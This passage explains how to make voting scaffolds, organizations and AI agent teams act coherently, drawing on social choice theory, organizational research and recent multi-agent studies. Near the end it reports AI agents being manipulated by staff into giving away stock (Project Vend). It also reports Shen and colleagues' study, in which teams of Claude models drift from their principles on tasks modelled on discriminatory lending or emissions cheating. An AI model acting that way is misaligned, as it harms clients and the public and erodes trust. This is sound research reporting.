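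The formula also assumes that every step has the same p. Suppose the model gets one step in the million right only 40% of the time, against a single rival answer. With k = 3, the vote gets that step right 23% of the time. Raising k to 4, which made the whole task likely to succeed in the table, lowers this to 16%. A builder therefore needs to know which steps are worst as well as the average error rate. For those steps, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one bad wording does not affect every sample.

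### Consistent voters with an inconsistent majority

Voting can also create an inconsistency that no voter has. Suppose the valve buyer samples three rankings of its suppliers.

| Sample | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. This is a Condorcet cycle. If the scaffold decides each swap by majority vote, the broker's money pump works again.

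The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, sometimes let the order of two options depend on a third, or always follow the same voter. For a purchasing system, the practical remedy is to have each sample score every supplier, average the scores, and store the results for later decisions. The stored averages, like a planner's fixed scores, cannot produce a cycle. However, a sample whose scores range from 0 to 100 has more influence on the averages than one whose scores stay between 40 and 60.

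Yes-or-no judgments can conflict in the same way. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose a company's rules require the system to order from supplier A if and only if A can deliver on time and the price is within budget.

| Voter | On time? | Within budget? | Place the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
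| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter applies the rule correctly, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the order that follows from them, which would look like a malfunction in an audit log.

The scaffold can avoid the contradiction by taking votes only on the conditions and applying the rule in code, or by taking votes only on the order. The choice matters. Suppose three voters each have an independent 80% chance of judging each condition correctly.

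| True situation | Order approved after votes on the conditions (%) | Order approved after a vote on the order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80 | 70 |
| Only one condition holds | 9 | 7 |

Voting on the conditions approves more good orders but also slightly more bad ones. Another advantage is that the log records which condition failed.

Voting in layers can change the result too. Suppose three leads each collect votes from three workers and report only the majority verdict. If two groups split 2–1 for yes and the third votes 3–0 for no, two of the three leads report yes, although five of the nine workers voted no. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* avoids this by having each lead report the number of yes votes, so the result matches that of a full count.

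### Repairing inconsistent probabilities

A planner often needs probabilities, and a model can give inconsistent ones. Suppose it gives a 0.6 chance that the valves arrive on time and, when asked separately, a 0.6 chance that they don't. A broker could sell the model's owner two tickets for 0.60 each, one that pays 1 if the valves are on time and one that pays 1 if they are not. The owner would pay 1.20 and always get back 1.

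The scaffold can replace the two numbers with the nearest pair that adds up to 1, here 0.5 and 0.5. Mathematicians call this a projection. If the valves arrive on time, the original pair has a total squared error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and the repaired pair has 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The totals are the same if the valves arrive late. For any pair whose sum differs from 1 by e, the repair lowers the total squared error by e²/2, whichever outcome occurs. The argument goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, and Predd and colleagues later extended it to other ways of scoring forecasts.

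The guarantee applies to the two forecasts together, so one of them can still get worse. If the valves arrive on time, the squared error of the on-time forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25, but the error of the late forecast falls by more. The gain is small unless the inconsistency is large, and the repair adds no new information about the supplier.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested such repairs. They used ten rules of probability to check whether a model's forecasts for related questions were consistent, and measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Forecasts of 0.6 for both a statement and its negation give a guaranteed profit of about 0.04, four times the paper's threshold for a failed check. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this negation check more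 than half the time.

Their scaffold, ArbitrageForecaster, works as follows:

1. It takes a question and has a model write a related one, such as its negation or a paraphrase.
2. It asks the base model for a probability for each question.
3. It finds the consistent set of probabilities that earns the trader the largest guaranteed profit against the original forecasts.
4. It returns the new probability for the original question.

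The scaffold's forecasts can still be inconsistent, because it pairs each question with a different one. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The scaffold then returns about 0.55 for the question and about 0.65 for its paraphrase, though the two should match. Applying the scaffold to its own output helps, but each extra level doubles the number of forecasts, so four levels need 16 forecasts for a single question.

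With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the checks it used, and its consistency on them increased with each level. Neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other checks reliably improved. This fits the arithmetic of the valve example, because the scaffold returns only one of the repaired numbers, while the guarantee applies only to the full set.

The experiment was small, with one weak model and three of the ten checks, but its result is a useful warning because more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate when Paleka and colleagues compared different models. The correlation between overall consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. Better models are probably better at both, but a scaffold can add consistency without the knowledge that usually accompanies it. For example, a forecaster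 that gives every question a probability of 0.5 passes all three checks the scaffold used.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The valve buyer can discard extra drafts of an order, but it can't take back a non-refundable order. The system therefore has to vote on such actions before taking them, and a simple majority is often the wrong rule. If a bad order costs 40,000 and rejecting a good one only causes a day's delay, the system should require more than five approvals out of nine. Li and Hai prove that as wrong approvals become more harmful relative to wrong rejections, the best rule never becomes less strict.

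They also measured the benefit on items they had not used to set the rules, varying how serious each kind of error was relative to the other. With a simple majority, the average loss was 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of required approvals according to the seriousness of each error, assuming voters err independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. A builder can therefore get most of the benefit from an honest estimate of how serious each kind of error is.

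Requiring unanimity protects less than it appears to when voters' errors are correlated. Five independent voters who would each approve a bad order 25% of the time would all approve it about 0.1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.6, the level Li and Hai found between different model families, they would all approve it about 5% of the time. If errors are more correlated on bad orders than on good ones, unanimous approval can even become weaker evidence that an order is good.

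For an irreversible action, the scaffold should add a check that does not share the voters' errors, such as a comparison with the factory's original request. It should also limit the number of votes, because sampling until one answer has the required lead will eventually produce a winner even when the model's answers are little better than guesses. If no answer has that lead after, say, 15 votes, the scaffold should stop and pass the case and the competing answers to a person.

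## How organizations of fallible people act coherently

People in organizations forget instructions, disagree about aims and misread evidence, yet many companies, courts and fire services pursue the same purpose for decades. Much of the research on organizations attributes this to how they divide up decisions, since their members are no more consistent than anyone else. For example, companies required several approvals for costly, irreversible decisions long before computers existed.

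### Limited attention and decision premises

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics, started from the limits of the individual. A person can attend to only a few things at once, knows only some of the options, and can't foresee all their consequences. Simon called decision-making within these limits bounded rationality. People often satisfice, which means they set a standard and accept the first option that meets it. If one applicant in five is good enough to run a warehouse, a manager who satisfices will interview five people on average, while one who insists on the best must interview every applicant.

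A manager who satisfices hires the first applicant who is good enough, so the order in which applicants arrive determines who gets the job. These choices fit only a crude ranking with two levels, good enough and not good enough. A hundred managers who each satisficed by their own standards would not produce a common policy.

Simon (1997), in *Administrative Behavior, 4th Edition*, complains that discussions of administration concentrate on getting things done and neglect the choice of what to do. The book first appeared in 1947, and later editions kept the original text and added chapters of commentary (*Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations*, 2019). Simon explains how an organization coordinates choices in terms of decision premises, the things a person takes as given when deciding. These are either value premises, about what to aim for, or factual premises, about how the world is. People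 who receive most of their premises from others have much less left to decide.

Consider a city that wants to reduce its losses from fire:

| Person | Takes as given | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| City council | Tax revenue, and last year's fire losses | How much to spend on the fire service |
| Fire chief | The budget, and the aim of reducing losses | How to divide the money between prevention and firefighting |
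| Station captain | An engine must reach any address in the district within eight minutes | Shifts, training and repairs |
| Dispatcher | A card that lists which engines to send to each address | Whether the caller is describing a fire |
| Firefighter | The captain's order to search the second floor | Which room to enter first |

Each row turns a goal from higher up into a narrower subgoal, so nobody has to keep the whole plan in mind. The dispatcher's card is a routine, a stored response to a recurring situation. Two dispatchers who disagree about firefighting will still send the same engines, as will a new dispatcher on the first day. If the engines arrive late at a fire, the chief can change the card, and every dispatcher will follow the new version from the next call.

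The scheme depends on people accepting premises they did not choose. Simon took this part of the theory from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, who observed that employees follow orders without much thought if the orders fall within certain limits. A captain will accept a new shift pattern but may refuse an order to falsify response times.

### Firms that never settle their conflicts

In the fire service, the council states a purpose and everyone else works out the details. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that large firms rarely have a single purpose. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, each with their own demands. The members bargain over goals but leave many conflicts unresolved, which Cyert and March called quasi-resolution of conflict.

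Suppose the production manager of a pump manufacturer wants long runs of a single model, because every changeover takes a day, while the sales manager wants to accept custom orders. The firm can avoid deciding which goal matters more by attending to them in turn. In March a large customer complains, so the factory takes custom orders. In June costs exceed the budget, so it goes back to long runs. The firm treats each goal as a minimum standard and attends to it when results fall below that standard. Firms also adjust these standards in light of past performance.

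This is easier when a firm has slack, meaning more resources than it needs to keep the members of the coalition from leaving. If the manufacturer keeps three weeks' worth of finished pumps in a warehouse, sales can promise quick delivery and production can keep its long runs. The stock costs money, but the two managers no longer have to agree. When a recession forces the firm to sell the stock, the conflict comes back.

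Attending to goals one at a time can be wasteful. Suppose the firm sells its inventory at a discount every spring to raise cash, then rebuilds it at full price every autumn to please customers. A wholesaler who noticed the pattern could use the firm as a money pump, profiting each year by buying in spring and selling back in autumn. The firm lacks preference coherence, but it can survive for a long time if the losses are small relative to its profits.

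### Requiring one approval or two

People who share a goal can still misjudge which projects serve it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled how an organization's structure combines such mistakes. In their hierarchy, a project goes to the next reviewer only if the previous one approves it, and it needs every approval. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any reviewer approves it. If each of n reviewers independently approves a project with probability p, the chance that the organization accepts it is

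hierarchy: pⁿ

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Structure | Good projects accepted (%) | Bad projects accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 30 |
| Hierarchy of two | 64 | 9 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96 | 51 |

Which structure earns more depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. The next table shows the average profit per proposed project, before review costs. It assumes that half the projects are good and that each good one earns 10.

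| Loss from a bad project | Hierarchy | One reviewer | Polyarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.02 | 3.40 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 1.85 | −0.50 | −2.85 |

An organization that moves from a polyarchy to a hierarchy rejects 32 more of every 100 good projects and 42 more of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the hierarchy is better whenever a bad project loses more than 32/42, or about 76%, of what a good one earns. If only one project in ten is good, that threshold falls to about 8%. A publisher who can print a small edition cheaply might therefore let any editor accept a book, while a hospital should require several signatures to approve a new surgical procedure.

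Reviewing also takes time. With equal numbers of good and bad projects, the hierarchy needs an average of 1.55 reviews per project, because the second reviewer sees only the projects the first one approves. The polyarchy needs 1.45, because it stops at the first approval. A committee in which both members review every project would need two reviews per project to reach the same decisions.

A larger committee can reduce both kinds of error. If three people review each project and two must approve, the committee accepts about 90% of the good projects and 22% of the bad ones. If each bad project loses 10, average profit rises to 3.40, compared with 2.75 for the hierarchy. The committee needs about 1.45 more reviews per project, so it is worthwhile if a review costs less than about 0.45. Sah and Stiglitz show that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals also rises, but by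 less than the number of members added.

Like the jury theorem, these figures depend on errors being independent. They also depend on people reviewing equally carefully in every structure, which Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge is a simplification. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same project may read it less closely. If both reviewers in the hierarchy then approved half the bad projects, 25% would get through, only slightly fewer than the 30% that one careful reviewer approves.

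Some evidence comes from real firms. *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (Csaszar, 2012) examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds and found that a fund's decision structure affected how often it rejected good investments and accepted bad ones. But funds choose their own structures, so some of the difference may come from the kind of manager who prefers to decide alone.

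### Markets with random traders

A market coordinates people who have no common purpose and no superior. Economists often judge it by its allocative efficiency, the share of the maximum possible gains from trade that people achieve. In Edward Chamberlin's 1948 experiment, buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in private. Prices were volatile, and the participants achieved only part of the possible gains. In 1962, Vernon Smith had participants trade in a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can publicly announce offers at any time. Prices quickly approached the equilibrium, the level at which supply equals demand, and the gains came close to the maximum.

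Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked in 1993 how much of this success depended on the traders. They replaced people with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random offers and learned nothing. In one version, a rule they called a budget constraint kept buyers from bidding more than they valued the item and sellers from asking less than it had cost them. In the other version, traders could make offers that would lose them money. Gode and Sunder also compared the programs with graduate students of business, according to a survey by Ladley. The constrained programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains, about as much as the students did, while the unconstrained programs achieved less.

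A small market shows how random offers can lead to a good outcome. Suppose two buyers value a tonne of wheat at 100 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 30 and 110. The largest possible gain is 70, from a single trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 30. If all four trade regardless of losses, the total gain is only 160 − 140 = 20, an efficiency of 29%.

With the constraint, the seller at 110 can never trade. The other seller, whose cost is 30, accepts the higher of two random bids if it covers that cost. Otherwise both buyers bid again. The buyer at 100 wins about 74% of the time because only that buyer can bid above 60. When the buyer at 60 wins, the gain is 30 instead of 70. Average efficiency is therefore about 85%, although no trader is trying to make a good deal.

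The result depends on who else is in the market. If the weaker buyer values the wheat at 35 instead of 60, the stronger one wins about 94% of the time and average efficiency also rises to about 94%. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, attribute the high efficiency to the market's rules, provided that traders follow them, but also discuss the shape of supply and demand. The high efficiency in the 1993 simulations also depends on a small detail of the rules. Every trade cancelled all open offers, so the traders kept drawing new random ones.

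A market can be efficient while its prices jump around. In the small market, the trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 30 creates a gain of 70 whether the price is 31 or 99. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that the average price among random traders can differ considerably from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that one can predict the difference from the probabilities of the offers. Their objection applies to Gode and Sunder's claim about prices but leaves the efficiency result largely intact.

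Gjerstad and Shachat compared how much prices varied within a trading period in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for the constrained random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a model in which traders estimate an offer's chance of success and learn from past offers. Stable prices therefore seem to require some learning, though much less than full strategic reasoning.

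They also argue that the "budget constraint" is not a market rule. A market organizer can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but can't know how much they value the wheat. A buyer who refuses to pay 70 for something worth 60 to them is exercising judgment, and the experiment built that judgment into the programs. This is a strong objection to the claim that market rules alone produced the efficiency. The result is still surprising, because refusing to trade at a loss takes very little rationality. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, now says that some market outcomes hold up regardless of the traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it. On this evidence, efficient allocation falls mostly in the first group and stable prices mostly in the second.

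### Groups as agents

People sue companies for breaking promises, but they don't sue markets. In their 2011 book *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. On their account, an agent has beliefs about the world, aims, and some way of acting on both. It doesn't have to be conscious, so a company could qualify without having feelings.

List and Pettit's argument starts from the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions contradict each other. A group that acts on such votes will eventually make conflicting commitments. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule for connected questions can treat all members alike, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and still give complete and consistent answers for every possible set of votes. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes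 adopt a view that differs from its members' views on the same question.

A company's official view can be one that every director rejects. Suppose a company's policy is to close a factory if and only if demand has fallen, the building is unsafe and repairs would cost too much. Each of three directors believes that two of these conditions are met, and each rejects a different one, so all three think the factory should stay open. But every condition has a 2–1 majority, so if the board votes on the conditions and applies the policy, it closes the factory. Someone who wants to predict what the company will tell a court or the trade union has to know its policy and past decisions, because the directors' opinions about closing the factory would suggest the wrong answer.

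The board could take a trial vote on each new question instead of always voting on the conditions. It would then compare the result with earlier decisions and revise whichever one causes a conflict.

A sceptic could still say that "the company believes" is shorthand for three people following a procedure. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members. But they argue that the group's view on one question depends on everything the members think and on how the group is organized, so the members' views on that question can't replace the group's. Another objection is that a company counts as an agent partly because courts, customers and other outsiders hold it to its word. If so, those outsiders are part of what keeps the company consistent.

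### The garbage-can model

Many decisions look less orderly than a board applying its policy. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", which have inconsistent preferences, poorly understood methods and members who come and go. Its main example is the university. The paper treats each occasion for a decision as a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they happen to have.

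They turned this idea into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems, which works as follows:

1. In each of the first ten periods, one new choice and two new problems arrive.
2. Every problem attaches itself to the available choice that looks closest to a decision.
3. Every decision maker works on whichever permitted choice looks closest to a decision.
4. The organization makes a choice once the effort spent on it covers all the problems attached to it.

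An organization can make a choice by resolving the problems attached to it, but it can also decide by oversight or by flight. In a decision by oversight, it makes the choice quickly, before any problem attaches to it. In a decision by flight, the problems move to another choice, and the organization makes the first one without solving them. Suppose a department cannot agree on hiring a lecturer because the meetings turn into arguments about workload. When the dean sets up a committee on workload, the argument moves there, and the department hires the lecturer the following week with the workload unchanged.

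Cohen and colleagues ran 324 versions of their simulation with different structures and workloads. On average, the simulated organization made 9.0 of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. Even with a light load, when the decision makers had three times the energy that the problems required, they made 45% of choices by flight or oversight. Important choices were especially likely to be made this way.

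Structure made a large difference, as the percentage of choices that resolved problems shows:

| Load | Any problem can attach to any choice (%) | Important choices open only to important problems (%) | Each problem tied to one choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38 | 61 | 65 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 60 |
| Heavy | 35 | 23 | 50 |

The right-hand column gives some support to Simon's division of work, because problems that cannot move between choices are more likely to get solved. But this structure also left problems waiting longer and, in most cases, slowed decisions. The worst combination let any problem attach to any choice but gave each choice a single decision maker. It would have looked efficient to an observer who counted decisions, because it made nearly all of them, but it solved almost no problems.

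These numbers follow from the rules of a simulation, whereas real people can set priorities, remember earlier meetings and refuse to reopen an argument. The model remains influential, and Fioretti and Lomi (2008) rebuilt it with more modern methods in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. Cohen and colleagues said the model describes part of what almost any organization does, but never all of it. A university may hire lecturers in this haphazard way and still pay them by routine on the same day every month.

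### Subgoals that displace the purpose

Organizations with clear goals and strict routines have a different weakness. Simon noticed that people come to identify with their own unit and judge decisions by its subgoal. This helps make the division of work effective, since the station captain worries about response times without being told to. But people may also keep pursuing a subgoal after it has stopped serving the organization's purpose.

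The sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1940 as a displacement of goals, in which officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot on Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because serving on Byrd's American expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. The officials applied the rule consistently but without considering its purpose, which was presumably to test a person's attachment to the country.

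Numerical targets can do more damage than rules, because people look for the easiest way to meet them. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff sales targets meant to strengthen customer relationships. Under pressure to meet them, employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, which made the branches look successful by the measure managers were watching.

In the fire service, the same thing could happen if captains moved engines and inspectors to busy districts to meet the eight-minute target and prevention suffered elsewhere. The council could detect this by comparing response times with fire losses. It gets new response times every month, but it may need many years of data to tell whether losses have risen, because serious fires are rare and a few bad ones can dominate a year's total.

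## Building teams of AI models, and what happens to their alignment

Developers now divide work among agent teams, which are groups of model instances that work toward one goal in different roles. The instances can all run the same model, because their roles come from their instructions, their tools and the messages they receive. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs runs its newer businesses this way, with a lead agent above sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

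A team can work on several parts of a job at once, and one agent can check another's output. But agents can lose part of the goal each time they hand off work.

### How to build a team

Suppose the company with the valve-buying system wants to replace its single agent with a team. The order is still for 500 valves by 1 November, at no more than 40,000, but suppliers must now also have passed a safety audit. The developer has five things to settle:

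1. Divide the task where its parts depend least on each other. Ten agents can ask ten suppliers for quotes at the same time. Splitting the order among suppliers is a job for one agent, because each part of that decision depends on the others.
2. Assign roles. For each role, write down what the agent receives, what it must produce and which tools it can use. Only one agent needs access to the ordering interface.
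3. Decide who may veto. Fix the acceptance criteria before work starts, and set the number of rejections after which a person takes over.
4. Route the messages. Summaries keep prompts short, but every agent should receive the goal and the constraints word for word.
5. Merge the results, in ordinary code where possible. Then compare the merged result with the factory's original request.

| Role | Receives | Produces | Can block |
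|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The factory's request | Subtasks and acceptance criteria | Nothing |
| Quote agents | One supplier's details and the constraints | Price, delivery date, audit certificate | Nothing |
| Order writer | All quotes and the constraints | A draft order | Nothing |
| Critic | The original request, the quotes and the draft | Approval, or reasons for rejection | Any order |
| Human buyer | Drafts the critic has rejected three times | A final decision | Any order |

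Merging agents' work is hard because agents that can't see each other's work may make conflicting assumptions. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that analyse a company's accounts, one assuming that the financial year ends in December and the other that it ends in March. In the valve team, one quote agent might report prices with tax and another without. If the order writer takes an untaxed quote of 38,000 as the full price and the tax is 20%, the order will cost 45,600. A required field for tax would prevent this, but the developer has to think of it in advance. The developer can find such gaps by giving two agents the same subtask and comparing their outputs.

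### Fixed workflow or free discussion

In a fixed workflow, the scaffold determines which agent acts next and what it receives, whereas agents in a free discussion have equal status, read each other's messages and try to agree. Discussion suits jobs that can't be divided up in advance, but it works well only if the agents follow whichever member knows most.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with three exercises from research on human groups. In two, a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The researchers gave one of the team's four agents all the expert information, let the team talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. The agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small, older models. The table shows how much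 larger the team's error was than the expert's alone.

| Exercise | Team not told who the expert was (%) | Team told (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 79 | 82 |
| Yacht fire | 56 | 59 |
| Student president | 99 | 74 |

Naming the expert made no real difference in the first two exercises. The transcripts suggest that the other agents sought compromise instead of deferring to the expert. In one, the expert explained that the astronauts' suits already controlled their temperature, so a portable heater should stay low on the list. Another agent called these points valid but proposed a compromise that moved the heater up. In the Moon and student exercises, teams did worse the more their members compromised and better the more they deferred. The gap also widened as teams grew from two agents to eight. The majority vote also worked against the expert, who had one vote in four.

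Compromise helps when one member is hostile. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results barely changed.

They also ran discussions among stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single model (%) | Team, expert not named (%) | Team, expert named (%) | At least one member right (%) |
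|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's headline losses, from 6.3% to 41.1%, compare the team without a named expert to the right-hand column, a demanding standard because it assumes someone can pick out the right member for every question. That team was within two points of the best single model on four benchmarks and clearly behind only on MATH-500. With the expert named, the team beat the best single model on four of the five. However, the researchers identified the expert for each question from the models' performance on that question, which is information a deployed system doesn't have.

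The results suggest that when a developer knows which model is best at a task, that model should make the decision, and the others can supply evidence or criticism. Pappu and colleagues also recommend explicit roles and workflows, although they did not test a team with assigned roles.

### How errors spread

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model to compare a team whose members work independently with one that has a central reviewer. Each of n agents does a different subtask and gets it wrong with probability p. The whole job fails if any error survives. Without a reviewer, the chance of failure is

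1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a central agent catches a share d of the errors and has them corrected, the chance is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With six subtasks and a 5% error rate, the independent team fails 26% of the time. A central agent that catches 80% of errors lowers this to 6%. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the central agent adds none of its own. It also assumes that the central agent is equally likely to catch every error, which is doubtful if it runs on the same model as the workers.

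Measurements of how much errors grow in multi-agent systems vary too much to use for planning. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites experiments in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 with central coordination. In the paper's own model, the factor cannot exceed the number of subtasks, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 subtasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports an increase of only 4.6% for independent agents in one of its analyses. The figures probably measure different things, but both papers find that errors spread more when nobody reviews the agents' outputs.

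*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that debate between agents gave some of the same protection as a central reviewer, but that more communication did not always help. A hybrid design had a coordination overhead of 515%, compared with 285% for a purely central one, but their results showed no statistically significant difference. On one benchmark, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents performed better as they grew to seven members, then worse as they grew further.

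Hierarchy may also limit the damage from a faulty agent. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Huang and others put faulty agents in teams. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchical team and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

### The Team of Rivals

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues work at Isotopes AI, a company whose system analyses financial data. The system has more than 50 specialized agents with deliberately conflicting aims. Planners push for completeness, executors for something practical, and critics for correctness. Ordinary code determines the order of work:

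1. A planner turns the user's request into a plan with explicit acceptance criteria.
2. The user approves the plan.
3. Writer agents produce code, which runs on the data in a separate environment. The agents see summaries and sample rows but never the full data.
4. Critics compare the output with the criteria. Any critic can veto it, and the team then tries again under the same plan.
5. If the rejections continue, or if critics object for contradictory reasons, the system asks the user.

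Writer and critic agents run on models from different companies so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The agents exchange messages in a fixed format, and each receives only the information its role requires.

In one job, the system had to match nine invoices to a company's expense records. The writers' first attempts missed invoice numbers on one supplier's documents, dates on another's and amounts on a third's. The code critic rejected each attempt until the fields were complete, which took up to four tries. Without the critic, the later steps would have used blank values and produced a plausible but wrong report.

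Isotopes AI counted what happened in 522 sessions with its customers:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed all critics at the first attempt | 130 |
| Corrected after a code or chart critic objected | 344 |
| Corrected after the final critic objected | 7 |
| Approved by the critics but rejected by the user | 41 |

The company reports a success rate of 92.1%, which includes the 130 sessions that needed no correction. The critics caught the problems in 351 of the other 392 sessions, or 89.5%. Nearly all the benefit came from the critics that checked code and charts. The final critic caught only seven of the 48 problems that reached it.

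This is a company's test of its own product, with no independent record of which outputs were right. If a critic wrongly rejects good code and then approves the next version, the session counts as a caught error. If a user accepts a wrong analysis without noticing, it counts as a success. In the sessions that needed correction, retries used 38.6% of the credits customers paid for and 21.8% of the processing time.

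The company also compared the team with a single agent on the invoice task. The team was right in 18 of 20 runs and the single agent in 6 of 10. If the two were equally good, the team would still lead by this much about 8% of the time by chance. The team took 4.2 minutes per run, against one or two for the single agent. The researchers also asked the single agent to check its own work in five cases where its answer was correct, and it abandoned that answer in three. They didn't try this on wrong answers, so the test couldn't show whether self-checking corrects them.

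Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the result coherence, meaning that opposing demands keep the output within acceptable limits. This sense of the word is closest to goal consistency, and their figures give no information about preference coherence.

### What a manager added to an AI-run shop

The critics in the Team of Rivals can only approve or reject. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a manager agent with broader authority. In the first phase, a Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs added newer models, better tools and the manager, called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

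Under the manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Weeks with a loss became rare, but Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager.

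The manager and Claudius ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until someone pointed out that American law forbids such contracts. The two agents also spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Procedures helped more. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to customers. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic lists this among its most effective changes. A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts also did well, in part because its job did not overlap with Claudius's. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same phase, nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed.

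The manager also gave people a new target to manipulate. When the Wall Street Journal ran the shop in its newsroom, reporters staged a successful "boardroom coup" against the manager, according to the newspaper To Vima. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

### When a team behaves worse than its members

A team can also do its job well while breaking rules its members would follow on their own. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude models with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. They counted behaviour as aligned if it followed Claude's constitution, a set of principles that Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow.

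Ten tasks involved a simulated consultancy. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The team had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and a communications director who wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and an instruction to simulate the discussion, so role-playing alone can't explain the difference.

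The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager gave work to coding agents that approved each other's code:

- A news site wants a program that recommends the 50 articles that will get the most views. In the data, false stories tend to get more views than true ones. The ethics score depends on the share of misinformation among the recommendations.
- A hospital wants a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. The ethics score depends on how many cases the policy misses.

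The researchers scored the software by running it. For the proposals, they averaged the scores of seven AI graders from different companies. One set of questions covered eight ethical areas, such as discrimination and privacy, and another covered business value. Proposals lost points on business value if they replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so some of the trade-off between the two scores comes from the grading.

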